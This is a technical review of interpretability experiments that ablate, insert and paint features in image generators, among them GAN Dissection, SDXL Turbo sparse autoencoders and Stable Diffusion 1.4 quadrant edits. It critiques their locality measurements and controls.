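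In another experiment, *GAN Dissection* ablated 20 units that were active on visible defects. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 randomly chosen units left it at 43.17. The choice of units clearly mattered, but like the comparison with mismatched features in *D-Scope*, this one doesn't control for the size of the change.

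All these ablations cover the entire grid, so they identify which units an object depends on but not which positions matter. The tree units are active mainly on trees, which suggests that the important positions are there. Testing this would require ablating the tree units only on the trees, then only off them, and comparing the pictures. Counting tree pixels also doesn't measure how much the rest of the picture changed.

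### Adding a door at one position

The insertion experiment varies where the units are switched on. Bau and colleagues forced on 20 door units in layer 4 of a church generator at a single grid position, using the same values each time. In most positions, no door appeared. Doors could appear on buildings, particularly where there was already a window or brickwork, but not in the sky or on trees. In one picture, the insertion enlarged an existing door.

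When a new door did appear, it suited its surroundings. Across five buildings, the same intervention produced doors that differed in size, material and style, each aligned with its wall. The 20 units evidently contribute something more general than a fixed picture of a door, and the vectors around them help determine the details.

For the 2020 paper, the authors repeated the test at every grid position in 10,000 pictures. They chose the units by IoU instead of causal effect, and set each to a high level that it exceeds only 1 percent of the time. The pattern was the same, so it probably does not depend on one way of choosing units or one strength. The authors also built a painting program, GAN Paint, which they describe on the project page of *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). A user picks "door" or "tree" and paints over part of a picture, and the program switches on the corresponding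 20 units there. The brush stroke is an intervention mask drawn by hand, like those that Surkov and colleagues later used in SDXL Turbo.

### What happened to the missing doors

When inserting the door units in the sky produced no door, the effect might have disappeared in the next layer or persisted through most of the later layers. GAN Dissection tested this by inserting the door units at a sample of positions and recording how much every later layer changed. It divided each channel's change by that channel's average magnitude, so that channels with large values didn't dominate, and averaged the results within each layer. It plotted the insertions that visibly changed the picture separately from those that did not.

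The small change at layer 4 grew as it passed through the network and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, the last before the conversion to colour, the size of the change depended strongly on its surroundings. The same intervention produced larger changes near buildings than near trees and sky.

*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, describes later layers as able to veto a door that doesn't suit its context. Later layers might actively cancel the door signal in the sky, or they might need a second signal, such as one for a wall, before they can turn it into a door. Both would leave a smaller change at layer 14, so a veto is only one reading of the measurements. Bau and colleagues list how the generator suppresses the signal among their open questions. One way to test whether a second signal is missing would be to insert wall units and door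 units together in the sky.

A feature can be necessary for the content at one position without being sufficient to create it elsewhere, so a failed insertion does not prove that the feature has no role in drawing the object. In diffusion transformers, the context also includes the prompt.

The claim that the units are necessary applies only to a particular picture and a particular set of units, since the generator can draw windows without the window unit, and almost half of the tree pixels remained after the tree units were turned off. The ablations also covered the whole grid, so they can't show that the units were needed at the door's position.

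### How far a single insertion could spread

A door inserted at one position could not have changed the whole picture, whatever the units represent. Progressive GAN has no self-attention, and it normalises each position separately, so a change can spread only through convolution and enlargement of the grid. After layer 4, the picture passes through two convolutions at each of five grid sizes, from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256. With windows three positions wide, each pair of convolutions extends the change by two positions on every side. In output pixels this adds up to

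$$32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 62.$$

The network's design therefore limits the altered area to a width of 156 pixels, including the original 32-pixel square, and to 37 percent of the picture. Most insertions probably changed a smaller area, but GAN Dissection doesn't include an effect map showing how much smaller.

This limit can also make an edited image look wrong. *PandA*, which also edits GAN grids at chosen positions, can remove a tree but leave its shadow elsewhere in the image. In a diffusion model with self-attention, removing the tree could also remove the shadow, because self-attention connects distant positions. We therefore can't assume that the local results from Progressive GAN apply to such a model.

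### Changing a unit everywhere

Other GAN experiments change a unit at every position and record where the picture changes. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, replaced a channel's entire grid with its grid from another generated picture. They averaged the absolute change at each output pixel over many pairs of pictures and called the result an influence map, an early form of the effect map. The replacement values come from the generator, so each channel stays within its normal range, although its combination with the other channels may be new. In face generators, some channels mainly influenced the eyes or mouth, others the hair or background, and some influenced several of these areas. Averaging works for faces because they occupy similar places in each picture. It would work less well for churches, because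 trees and doors appear in different places from picture to picture and would blur together.

StyleGAN2, a later GAN, has this arrangement built in. For each channel it computes one number, a style parameter, that scales the channel at all grid positions. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, measured where the picture responds to a very small change in each parameter and compared the most responsive area with segmented regions such as hair or mouth. In a face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 parameters that act on the grids (30.9 percent) affected mainly the same type of region in most of 1,000 pictures. Single parameters controlled whether an ear was visible, its shape or whether it had an earring. The proportion was lower for cars (15.3 percent) and bedrooms (7.8 percent). Scaling a channel can have a local effect because it changes little where the channel's value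 is close to zero. Adding a decoder direction at every position, by contrast, makes just as large a change where the feature was inactive. Wu and colleagues found that none of the other 3,040 parameters, which act where the network converts its grids into colours, had a localised effect. Changing them altered colours but not shapes, and in the finest layers the change covered the whole image.

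## SDXL Turbo: measuring change inside and outside the active area

The GANs in those experiments had no self-attention, so a local change could spread only a limited distance. SDXL Turbo has self-attention and therefore no such limit. Surkov and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) strengthened or weakened its features where they were already active, then compared how much the picture changed inside and outside the active area. Features from an early block changed the picture almost as much outside as inside, but features from a late block changed it three to five times as much inside as outside.

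### What the four blocks seem to do

Surkov and colleagues chose the four blocks by switching off blocks one at a time. The pictures they made this way for five prompts also suggest what each block does. Without down.2.1, the whole composition changed, including the framing and the size and orientation of objects. Without up.0.1, most of the colour and texture was missing. Switching off up.0.0 removed local details but left the composition mostly intact. The effect of switching off mid.0 was hard to describe. SDXL users already knew down.2.1 as the "composition" block and up.0.1 as the "style" block.

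Surkov and colleagues therefore hypothesise that down.2.1 determines the composition, mid.0 adds some abstract information about content, up.0.0 adds details, and up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style. These roles are only approximate, however. In their conference slides, they list changing style and adding objects as the uses of down.2.1, and changing colour and texture as the use of up.0.1. One feature in down.2.1 is most active in cartoons and another in anime drawings. A drawing style like these affects shapes throughout the picture, so it may be closer to composition than to surface texture.

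They trained a separate autoencoder for each block on pictures that SDXL Turbo made in one step. With 5,120 features, the autoencoders captured 59 to 74 percent of the variance in the blocks' updates at $k = 10$ and 67 to 79 percent at $k = 20$. Without retraining, they also captured most of the variance in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in the original SDXL with 20 steps. After the first few steps, most of the active features stayed active from one step to the next.

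Two measurements support the description of up.0.1 as a block for colour and texture. For the first, Surkov and colleagues took the areas where a feature was active in ten pictures, computed their average colour, and measured how far individual pixels differed from it. On a scale from 0 to 765, the average difference was 73.8 for features in up.0.1, about 85 to 86 for the other blocks and 90.7 for random pictures. Areas that activate the same up.0.1 feature tend to be more alike in colour, though how alike varies a good deal between features.

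For the second measurement, they switched on one feature at a time with an empty prompt and compared each picture with the word "texture" using CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. Pictures from up.0.1 scored 0.20 on average, above the 0.18 for photographs of real textures and the 0.13 for random pictures. Pictures from up.0.0 also scored 0.18, although they had no apparent connection with the pictures that activated the same features. Neither measurement shows how far a feature's effect spreads, because the first describes only the area where the feature is active and the second applies the feature to the whole grid.

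### Scaling a feature and painting with it

The authors change a feature in two ways. The first scales what the feature already contributes. If $S_{ij}$ is the feature's activation at row $i$ and column $j$, the program computes

$$h'_{ij} = h_{ij} + \beta S_{ij}\mathbf{f}_\rho,$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the block's update at that position and $\beta$ is the strength. The size of the addition follows the activation map, so a collar feature that is strong at the throat and weak at the shoulder receives a larger push at the throat.

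The second way is to paint with a feature in an app called SAEPaint. A user chooses a block, a feature and a strength, then draws on the picture with a brush. The program applies the formula from the general test, using the brush strokes as the mask $M$, regardless of where the feature is active. For example, a user can put a collar on someone whose picture did not activate the collar feature.

Scaling tests whether the heatmap predicts where an existing feature has its effect. Painting can test whether the feature's direction still acts locally after it is moved to a new place. The authors measured the location of changes numerically for scaling, but judged the painted edits by eye.

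### The change inside and outside the active area

For the main measurement, Surkov and colleagues selected pictures for each feature from the 5 percent in which it was most active. They scaled the feature at strengths of −10, −5, 5 and 10. They then measured the Manhattan distance between each pixel's original and new colours, which ranges from 0 to 765, and averaged it inside and outside the feature's active area.

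A position counts as inside the active area if its activation is above the picture's median, and outside if its activation is zero. The authors chose the median threshold to exclude weak activations, but it often excludes none. If a feature is active at fewer than 128 of the 256 positions, the median is zero, so any activation above zero counts as inside.

The table gives the mean change inside the active area, then outside it, with the ratio of the two in brackets.

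| Block | Strength −10 | Strength −5 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 148.2 / 116.0 (1.3) | 124.2 / 94.4 (1.3) | 101.4 / 78.7 (1.3) | 128.9 / 105.6 (1.2) |
| mid.0 | 69.2 / 32.2 (2.1) | 39.4 / 18.5 (2.1) | 33.2 / 15.2 (2.2) | 59.9 / 29.8 (2.0) |
| up.0.0 | 105.3 / 38.4 (2.7) | 77.7 / 23.7 (3.3) | 63.6 / 23.3 (2.7) | 88.6 / 37.1 (2.4) |
| up.0.1 | 125.0 / 26.8 (4.7) | 73.1 / 16.4 (4.5) | 68.6 / 21.9 (3.1) | 98.9 / 34.7 (2.8) |

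The paper's caption gives the order as outside first and inside second, which is almost certainly a mistake. The first number is larger in all sixteen pairs, so if the caption were right, every block would change the picture more where its features were inactive. But the authors conclude in the text that features in up.0.0 and up.0.1 have a stronger effect inside the active area, with a smaller difference for down.2.1. Their painted examples also fit a stronger effect inside, since texture features from up.0.1 mostly change the area under the brush.

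With the order corrected, down.2.1 differs clearly from the other blocks in how much its features change the picture outside their active area. At a strength of −10, the mean change there is 116, or about 39 of the 255 brightness levels in each colour channel, compared with about 27, or 9 levels per channel, for up.0.1. At the other three strengths, down.2.1 features change the picture more outside their active area than any other block's features change it inside theirs. The heatmap of a down.2.1 feature is therefore a poor guide to where the picture will change.

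The heatmap better predicts where up.0.1 features change the image, although less so when the features are strengthened. As the strength goes from −10 to 10, the change inside the active area falls from 125 to 99 and the change outside it rises from 27 to 35, so the ratio drops from 4.7 to 2.8. Testing only negative strengths would have made these features look more local.

The scattering of active areas alone is unlikely to explain the low ratio of down.2.1. When small active areas are scattered over a picture, many inactive positions lie next to active ones, so a little blur at the edges can raise the outside average and lower the ratio. But the project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, describes the active areas in both down.2.1 and up.0.1 as scattered, and up.0.1 has the highest ratio.

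Features in mid.0 have an intermediate ratio of inside to outside change, about 2, but they change the picture least in absolute terms. At a strength of 5, their mean change is 33 inside the active area and 15 outside it. The outside change is small partly because these features change little anywhere, so ranking the blocks by outside change alone would be misleading.

Even for up.0.1, the ratio doesn't imply that most of the change is inside the active area. At −10, a feature with these average values would need an active area of about 45 positions, or 18 percent of the grid, for half of the total change to fall inside it. For down.2.1, it would need about 112 positions. The table doesn't include the sizes of the active areas, so we can't calculate the actual shares.

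### Why down.2.1 might spread so widely

The obvious explanation is that down.2.1 controls composition. If a feature changes a person's pose or the framing of a scene, edges and backgrounds move throughout the picture. Pixel distance counts all of this movement, even where an object has only shifted slightly. It therefore measures any change at a position, whether or not the feature's subject has spread there.

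But the order of the blocks could produce a similar result even if their features had no special roles. The generator runs down.2.1 first, then mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1, and the ratio at −10 rises in the same order. A vector added in an earlier block passes through more of the network, so even a meaningless one might spread further from down.2.1 than from up.0.1.

The effect of the autoencoder's reconstruction errors gives some support to this second explanation. When Surkov and colleagues replaced each block's update with its reconstruction at $k = 10$, the mean change in the picture was 65 for down.2.1 and 40 for up.0.1, even though the autoencoder for down.2.1 had captured more of the variance (74 percent against 67). The picture therefore seems more sensitive to errors at down.2.1. The comparison isn't clean, because the two blocks' updates may differ in size and the errors are present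 at every position. Still, it suggests that we shouldn't attribute all of the wide effect to what individual features represent.

The strengths in the table may also exaggerate the spread, because they are far larger in magnitude than the −1 that would remove a feature's contribution. Doubling the negative strength from −5 to −10 increases the inside change by 71 percent for up.0.1 but by only 19 percent for down.2.1. Perhaps the down.2.1 pictures already differ so much from the originals at −5 that doubling the strength mainly changes how they differ, not how much.

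If so, the inside and outside averages would both be close to the distance between two unrelated pictures, so their ratio would be close to 1. A test at −1 would help check this. At strength 5, the down.2.1 pictures change less and the ratio is still 1.3, which is some evidence against a large effect of this kind.

### The missing comparisons

The table has no random-direction control, which would help separate the effects of the features from those of the blocks. If random vectors weighted by the same activation maps also gave a ratio of about 1.3 in down.2.1, the wide spread would mainly be a property of the block. If they gave a ratio of 3, the learned features would account for much of the difference. Without this control, the table supports a comparison between blocks more strongly than a claim about what any feature does.

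Scaling also changes a feature only where it is already active, so the experiment can't distinguish a tiger-texture feature that works wherever someone applies it from one that works only on tigers. The experiment doesn't include masks of the same size in other parts of the picture either.

The averages also don't show how much features differ. A ratio of 4.7 for up.0.1 could come from thousands of fairly local features, or from many very local ones and a minority with wide effects. Surkov and colleagues report standard deviations across features for most of their other scores, but the locality table has only means. Someone who wants to rely on the heatmap of a particular up.0.1 feature still has to test that feature.

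The size of the changes is harder to compare between blocks than the ratio, which compares two areas of the same pictures after the same intervention. Activations may be larger in one block than in another, so the low figures for mid.0 could partly reflect small additions.

### Textures under a brush, and over the whole grid

The painted examples cover one of these gaps, because they apply features where the prompt would not have activated them. In one series, Surkov and colleagues drew several masks one after another and added a different up.0.1 feature within each. Each edit changed the texture in its own area, and they report that the rest of the picture was unaffected. The strength was 240, and since the decoder directions have length 1, each edit added a vector of length 240 at every painted position.

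The pictures that most activate these features suggest why the features can move between objects. One feature responds to an African wild dog, a woman's leopard-print top and an animal-print ottoman, which share a spotted pattern that can appear on many kinds of surface. A tiger feature similarly responds to a live tiger and a mural of one. When the authors painted tiger or giraffe patterns onto a cat, they left its ears out of the mask.

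Texture features give a different impression when they are turned on over the whole grid. The authors tried this with three unrelated prompts, which asked for a colourful model, a dog playing with a ball and a classroom of excited students. A stripe feature can then affect the floor and the background as well as the dog, but those areas are also inside the mask.

Using the full grid makes more sense for a feature that concerns the whole scene. In the original SDXL, the authors did this with features they call "cartoon" and "evil", but used masks for ears, beards, fur and animal patterns. These choices suit the edits, but to compare the cartoon feature's reach fairly with that of the others, the authors would have to paint it in one corner.

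Features in up.0.0 fall between the two. They are good for adding local details if the surroundings are suitable. The researchers painted an ear feature from this block onto the ears of a cat and of a pirate, at strengths of 3 and 5. The same feature might do nothing on a wall, much as door units in the church GAN rarely produced doors in the sky. The average up.0.0 ratio of about 3 comes from pictures in which the features were already highly active, and so probably had the context they need.

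In the original SDXL, classifier-free guidance can make a painted edit seem to fail. The reason is in how the program combines the prediction without the prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$, and the prediction with it, $\epsilon_c$:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing).$$

Suppose the guidance strength $w$ is 5 and the feature shifts a prediction by $\delta$. Adding the feature to both passes moves the combined prediction by only $\delta$, because the shift cancels in the difference between them. Adding it to the prompted pass alone moves the combined prediction by $5\delta$. Surkov and colleagues add it to the prompted pass and subtract it from the other, which moves the combined prediction by $9\delta$.

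The arithmetic is simplified, because a real feature won't shift both predictions equally, but it explains how an edit can almost disappear even though the feature affects each pass. An experimenter who overlooked this could wrongly conclude that the feature has no effect at the chosen position. SDXL Turbo runs without guidance by default.

### RIEBench: moving features between two pictures

RIEBench, a benchmark for representation-based image editing, tests whether features can make a requested edit with little change to the rest of the picture. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with "pig" in place of "bunny". SDXL Turbo generates both pictures from the same noise. The program then generates the bunny picture again while transferring features from the pig picture into it.

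A segmentation model, grounded SAM2, first finds the relevant object in each picture from a short text such as "bunny" or "pig". The program then compares how active each feature is inside the two masks. If $d_\rho$ is the average activation of feature $\rho$ on the pig, and $o_\rho$ is its average activation on the bunny, the score is

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{d_\rho}{\sum_{\sigma} d_\sigma} - \frac{o_\rho}{\sum_{\sigma} o_\sigma}.$$

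Each fraction is the feature's share of the total activation inside that mask. If a snout feature accounted for 4 percent of the activation on the pig and 1 percent on the bunny, it would score 0.03. The program ranks features from all four blocks together, then adds some of the pig's features and subtracts some of the bunny's. The generator receives the original prompt throughout, including the word "bunny".

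The prompts come from nine categories of PIEBench, an earlier benchmark, including changes of object, pose, colour, material, background and style. Surkov and colleagues checked the first 50 examples in each category and kept those where both pictures contained what the prompts asked for and the masks selected the right areas. This left 296 examples, with between 20 (pose) and 47 (style) per category. The results therefore come from cases where generation and segmentation had already worked.

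The transfer method also varies. For colour, material and background, the program inserts features under the mask from the original picture. It averages the activations because the two masks have different shapes, and this loses their arrangement. For style, it sets each feature to one value across the whole grid. In an example that turns a photograph of a clown into pixel art, the authors conclude that they should have used fewer features and probably a lower strength.

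Two scores measure each edit. CLIP compares the new picture with the edit prompt, and a higher score means a closer match. LPIPS compares the new picture with the original, and a lower score means less has changed. Varying the number of features and their strength produces a curve for each method, and comparing the curves shows which method reaches the highest CLIP score for a given amount of change.

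They compare the SAE features with two alternatives. The first transfers individual neurons (each block has 51,200). The second, activation steering, adds the whole update from inside the pig's mask and subtracts the whole update from inside the bunny's. In the June 2025 version of the paper, they report that SAE features did better than both in every category except deleting objects.

The advantage over steering needs qualification, since the same passage describes steering as highly effective. At a strength of 1, transferring more features brings the result closer to that of steering, apart from the reconstruction error. This is expected, because all the features together approximate the whole update. The autoencoder's benefit is that it lets an experimenter transfer only a few features to make a smaller or more selective edit.

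### Which blocks the edits used

RIEBench also tests the roles of the blocks, because its ranking can include features from any of them. Features in up.0.1 were selected most often for edits of colour, material, background and style, and features in up.0.0 were selected most often for the other categories. Features in mid.0 had little influence. For the two late blocks, these results agree with the locality table and the painted examples.

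The ranking rarely chose features from down.2.1, which surprised the authors because painting with that block had strong effects. One possible reason is that the two prompts in a pair are nearly identical and the noise is the same, so the compositions are often similar. A feature that is equally active in both pictures scores close to zero, even if changing it would alter the whole picture. The counts are therefore a better measure of which blocks differ between the two pictures than of how much control each block has.

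### Why the scores cannot locate an edit

RIEBench uses masks to choose features and insert them, but its scores apply to the whole picture. LPIPS compares two pictures at many positions and averages the results into one number. As an invented example, suppose the bunny covers a quarter of the picture. One edit changes only the bunny, by 0.4, and another changes every part of the picture by 0.1. Both edits average 0.1, even though 75 percent of the second edit's change is outside the bunny.

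The CLIP score doesn't solve this problem, because it compares the whole picture with a sentence. If the animal looks like a pig, the score may be high whether or not the trees behind it have moved. A good edit must also change the original, so a higher LPIPS score may simply mean that the object is large. The benchmark already has object masks, so it could report the change inside and outside them separately. But this would locate the effect of a set of features from several blocks, and testing one heatmap would still require changing one feature at a time.

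A whole-picture score can miss a lot when an edit deletes an object. In one example, the original picture shows a lion in a suit at a table with a laptop, and the edit prompt leaves out the laptop. The program subtracts features under the laptop's mask and adds features of the table from the second picture. The laptop disappears from its original place but appears somewhere else, which Surkov and colleagues describe as a frequent failure.

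The original prompt is probably part of the reason the laptop remains. The new picture still uses that prompt, so cross-attention can supply "laptop" to positions outside the mask, and the blocks that the program doesn't change also receive the word. The edit prompt describes a lion at a table but doesn't specify that there should be no laptop, so CLIP may score the picture as a good match even though the laptop is still there.

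In such a picture, the features under the mask influenced whether a laptop appeared at that spot but did not determine whether the picture contained one. An effect map would show change in two separate areas, where the laptop had been and where it reappeared. A laptop detector run on the whole picture would still find a laptop, which would show that the deletion had failed.

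## Stable Diffusion 1.4: confining an object to one quadrant at early, middle and late steps

SDXL Turbo can make a picture in a single step, so tests in that mode can't show whether a feature's control over a place changes during generation. Tinaz and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) studied this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 50 denoising steps per picture. They tried to confine an object, such as a dog, to one quarter of the picture by adding the object's features there. The object ended up in the chosen quarter 80 percent of the time when they did this in the early steps, but only 23 percent of the time when they did it in the last steps, which is about the rate expected if the edit had no effect.

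### Separate features for each stage

The study measures time from $t = 1.0$, when the latent is pure noise, to $t = 0.0$, when the picture is finished. Tinaz and colleagues collected activations at $t = 1.0$, 0.5 and 0.0 from the cross-attention block in the U-Net's bottleneck and the nearest one on either side. They trained a separate autoencoder for each block and time. The outer two blocks have 16 by 16 positions, while the bottleneck has 8 by 8 positions, each corresponding to 64 by 64 pixels of a 512-pixel picture. All the interventions are in the bottleneck, where a quadrant contains 16 positions.

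Each autoencoder learns its own dictionary, so a dog feature at $t = 1.0$ has no fixed counterpart at $t = 0.5$. Features are matched between times by comparing the objects that each tends to mark. Comparing early and late interventions therefore means comparing features with similar labels, rather than following one feature through the whole process.

Most activation maps mark a region with one kind of content, such as a plate or the background, and several features often mark the same region. Other features are active almost uniformly across the picture, and the authors suggest that these represent style, setting or mood. A third group is active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture shows. The authors suspect that the autoencoder uses these features to reduce its reconstruction error when it can't find $k$ meaningful ones. The pictures that activate such a feature most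 strongly usually have nothing visible in common, even though its heatmap marks a definite place.

### Predicting the layout from the first step

At the first step, the model's estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable, but the activations already contain a rough layout. To extract it, Tinaz and colleagues take the most active features at each grid position and look up the objects associated with them. They average the word vectors of those objects' names and compare the result with the vector of a noun from the prompt. The positions where the vectors are similar enough form a predicted mask for that noun.

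The authors did this for 5,000 prompts and compared the predictions with masks that segmentation models produced from the finished pictures. In the bottleneck at the first step, the mean intersection over union was about 0.26, which for two regions of the same size means that about 41 percent of each overlaps the other. The score rises by the middle step and then levels off, so they conclude that the layout is mostly settled by then. The predicted masks are most accurate in the block just after the bottleneck and least accurate in the bottleneck itself, probably because its grid is coarser.

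A score of 0.26 is hard to judge without the score of a simple guess, such as always marking the centre of the picture. The test also leaves out nouns whose objects the detector did not find in the finished picture. The levelling off may partly reflect errors in the reference masks, which the authors say are often less accurate than their own late predictions. In one example, the middle and final masks for "church" are similar overall, but the final one leaves out the building's doors and windows, which may have their own features by then.

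Even if these features' activations predicted the layout perfectly, that would only be a correlation, because the starting noise and the prompt could determine both without the features affecting the layout.

### Two forms of the quadrant edit

To test whether the features do have an influence, the authors choose an object and collect every feature whose associated objects include it. They then try to raise those features in the target quadrant and switch them off elsewhere. If $Q$ is the set of positions in the quadrant, $C$ the set of features and $z_{ij,c}$ the activation of feature $c$ at position $(i,j)$, the intended edit is

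$$\tilde z_{ij,c} = \begin{cases}\beta & (i,j)\in Q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

for every $c$ in $C$, where $\beta$ is the strength. To avoid reconstruction error, the authors change the block's update $h_{ij}$ directly:

$$\tilde h_{ij} = \begin{cases}h_{ij}+\beta\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{f}_c & (i,j)\in Q\\[2pt] h_{ij}-\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{f}_c & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They describe the two forms as equivalent, but this isn't correct. The first form sets each activation to a given value, and the second adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the activation already there. Setting an activation to $\beta$ changes it by $\beta - z_{ij,c}$, so an equivalent edit would be

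$$\tilde h_{ij} = \begin{cases}h_{ij}+\sum_{c\in C}(\beta-z_{ij,c})\,\mathbf{f}_c & (i,j)\in Q\\[2pt] h_{ij}-\sum_{c\in C}z_{ij,c}\,\mathbf{f}_c & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The table shows the difference for one feature and an invented strength of 5.

| Position | Activation before | After setting | After adding or subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the quadrant | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Inside the quadrant | 3 | 5 | 8 |
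| Outside | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Outside | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The forms agree only where the activation was 0 inside the quadrant or 1 outside it. Inside the quadrant, the difference hardly matters at the strengths used in the paper. The amount added is $\beta$ times the length of the position's whole list of activations, and no single activation can exceed that length. At the strength of 4,000 used for early steps, the existing activation is at most one four-thousandth of the amount added.

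The difference could matter a great deal outside the quadrant. If a dog feature has an activation of 20 there, subtracting 1 leaves 95 percent of it in place. Where the feature was inactive, the same subtraction pushes the vector in the direction opposite to the feature's. If the experiment used the edit as written, it tests how strongly an addition attracts the object to a quadrant and may barely suppress the object elsewhere.

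### Why the edit needed such a large strength

A strength of 4,000 is extreme on the paper's scale. If the decoder directions have length 1, as they do in the SDXL Turbo study, each feature adds a vector at least hundreds of times longer than all the features the autoencoder detected there combined. Normalisation over the grid would then shrink the original content at every position, including those in the other three quadrants. Much of the remaining scene would have to come from parts of the network that the edit doesn't change. The scaling in the released code is worth checking before reusing the number.

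Tinaz and colleagues needed this strength to control the layout consistently, and they suggest two reasons. Skip connections carry information around the bottleneck, and the pass with the empty prompt is another route that avoids the edit. The first reason is convincing, because the bottleneck is the innermost part of the U-Net and every skip connection bypasses it. The second is harder to reconcile with how guidance works. If the edit changes only the prompted pass, their guidance strength of 7.5 should enlarge the edit's effect on the combined prediction, as in the SDXL example.

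### Success at each stage

The paper divides the process into three stages and uses the autoencoder trained at $t = 1.0$, 0.5 or 0.0 throughout the matching stage. It reports that the early autoencoder still works at neighbouring steps. CLIPSeg, a network that finds objects from a text description, scores each pixel for how well it matches the object's name. An edit succeeds if the centre of mass of those scores falls in the target quadrant. The test covers ten objects, including a bee, a book, a car and a door.

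| Stage | Share of the process | Strength $\beta$ | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | First 40% | 4,000 | 80% |
| Middle | Next 40% | 400 | 35% |
| Late | Last 20% | 1,000 | 23% |
| Random placement | | | 25% |

The 25 percent baseline is fair. If the four targets share a prompt and starting noise, an edit that does nothing will succeed exactly once in four attempts, because the centre of the unedited object is always in one of the quadrants. Ten objects and four quadrants make 40 combinations. If each had one picture, 35 percent would mean 14 successes, four more than an edit with no effect would achieve. The authors count the middle stage as a failure, and their slides, *Interpretable Diffusion*, describe the edits as unsuccessful in both later stages.

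The result at early steps is strong evidence that the features can influence where an object appears. The target quadrant is unrelated to the features' own heatmaps, so the intervention often adds the features where they would otherwise have been inactive. In the examples with a bee, a book and a dog, the object moved to each of the four quadrants. Unedited content, such as the flower in the bee pictures, remained.

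The score depends only on the object's position, so the test gives little evidence about whether the edit also changes the rest of the picture. The edit also uses all the object's features together, so a few of them might produce most of the effect. Repeating the edit at the same strength with features for an unrelated object would show whether any large disturbance in one quadrant tends to draw the original object there.

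### When the edit fails late

Besides timing, the three stages differ in strength and length: the middle strength is a tenth of the early one, and the late stage has half as many steps as either of the others. Better tuning would probably improve the results, according to the paper. However, a weak addition alone doesn't explain the middle-stage failures, because the edits visibly distorted the pictures without changing their layout. Vaguer features are also an unlikely cause, since by the paper's measure of cohesion, the objects associated with each feature became more alike from the early to the late autoencoder.

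In one of the middle-stage failures, Tinaz and colleagues tried to move a book to the top left of a picture in which a large book filled most of the scene. The large book stayed, but a tea cup in the top left turned into a book. The features therefore acted where the researchers added them, even though they did not move the existing object.

The centre-of-mass score can miss such an effect. Suppose the original book is centred 60 percent of the way across the picture and 60 percent of the way down, and accounts for 80 percent of the total CLIPSeg score. If a new book centred 25 percent of the way across and down accounts for the rest, the combined centre is at 53 percent in both directions. This is still in the bottom right, so the edit is scored as a failure even though the new book is at the centre of the target quadrant.

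To move an object late in the process, the generator has to draw it in the new place and remove it from the old one. In the early steps there is little to remove. Subtracting a fixed amount outside the quadrant may be too weak to remove the object late in the process, so the late failures could reflect poor removal more than a loss of control over what appears in the quadrant. A fairer late test would subtract the features' full contribution outside the quadrant and score the object's presence in each quadrant separately.

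The choice of block may also matter. By the late steps, the latent contains a nearly finished picture, and the skip connections can carry its layout around the bottleneck. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) trained one autoencoder on four blocks and all 50 steps of the original SDXL, and found that concept-related activations move from the earliest of these blocks towards later ones as denoising proceeds. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 behaves similarly, a late edit in the bottleneck could fail where the same edit in a later block would succeed.

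A late test that fails therefore doesn't show that a feature never controlled the place where it is active. Earlier steps may already have fixed the object's position, with earlier features contributing to it. Heatmaps match the finished picture best in the later steps, when these edits have the least control over the layout, so a sharp late heatmap may only reflect a layout that was already set.

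Results from Stable Diffusion 1.5 support this reading. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* takes the bottleneck's activations from six points in the process, about ten steps apart. A linear prediction from the previous point explains 67 percent of the variance at the later points, so the study trains its autoencoder on the part of each activation that this prediction misses. Each feature covers the whole process, with its own direction at every point. A quadrant test could therefore add the same feature at each point in turn, which isn't possible with a separate dictionary for each point.

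### Changing style over the whole grid

For style, Tinaz and colleagues add one feature at all 64 positions:

$$\tilde h_{ij} = h_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,\mathbf{f}_c, \qquad \beta_{ij} = \beta\,\frac{\lVert z_{ij}\rVert}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert z_{ij}\rVert}.$$

The fraction divides a total strength of $\beta$ among the positions, giving more to those with larger overall activations. At $\beta = 10$, the average position receives about 0.16. The quadrant edit doesn't divide its strength, so its value of 4,000 is on a different scale from the 8 to 10 used for style.

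The experiment used three features from $t = 0.5$, for cartoons, paintings and scenes with sea and sand, and similar features from the other two times. Pictures from 1,000 prompts were edited, and an edit counted as a success if it increased the CLIP similarity between the picture and the words associated with the feature by any amount.

| Stage | Mean increase in CLIP similarity | Success | LPIPS |
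|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.007 | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 0.021 | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 0.006 | 78% | 0.114 |

The paper's discussion of these results swaps the early and late success rates, but the rates for the individual features match the order given here.

Early edits change the picture most but bring it little closer to the intended style. The authors saw new compositions without a consistent style, including with the cartoon feature at every strength they tried, up to 40. In an earlier workshop version of the study, they tested early features that were active on comic-book covers, computer screens, books and game art. Pictures edited with the same feature shared patterns of lines and edge directions, but not an artistic style. The authors suggest that a "book" feature at this stage may represent things shaped like books more than books themselves.

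Edits at the middle steps give the clearest change of style. Raising the strength of the cartoon feature strengthened the cartoon look while the objects stayed in place. This was judged by eye, and the LPIPS score of 0.385 can't confirm it because LPIPS responds to changes in both texture and layout. Running the paper's segmentation models on each picture before and after the edit, then comparing the masks, could check whether the objects stayed in place.

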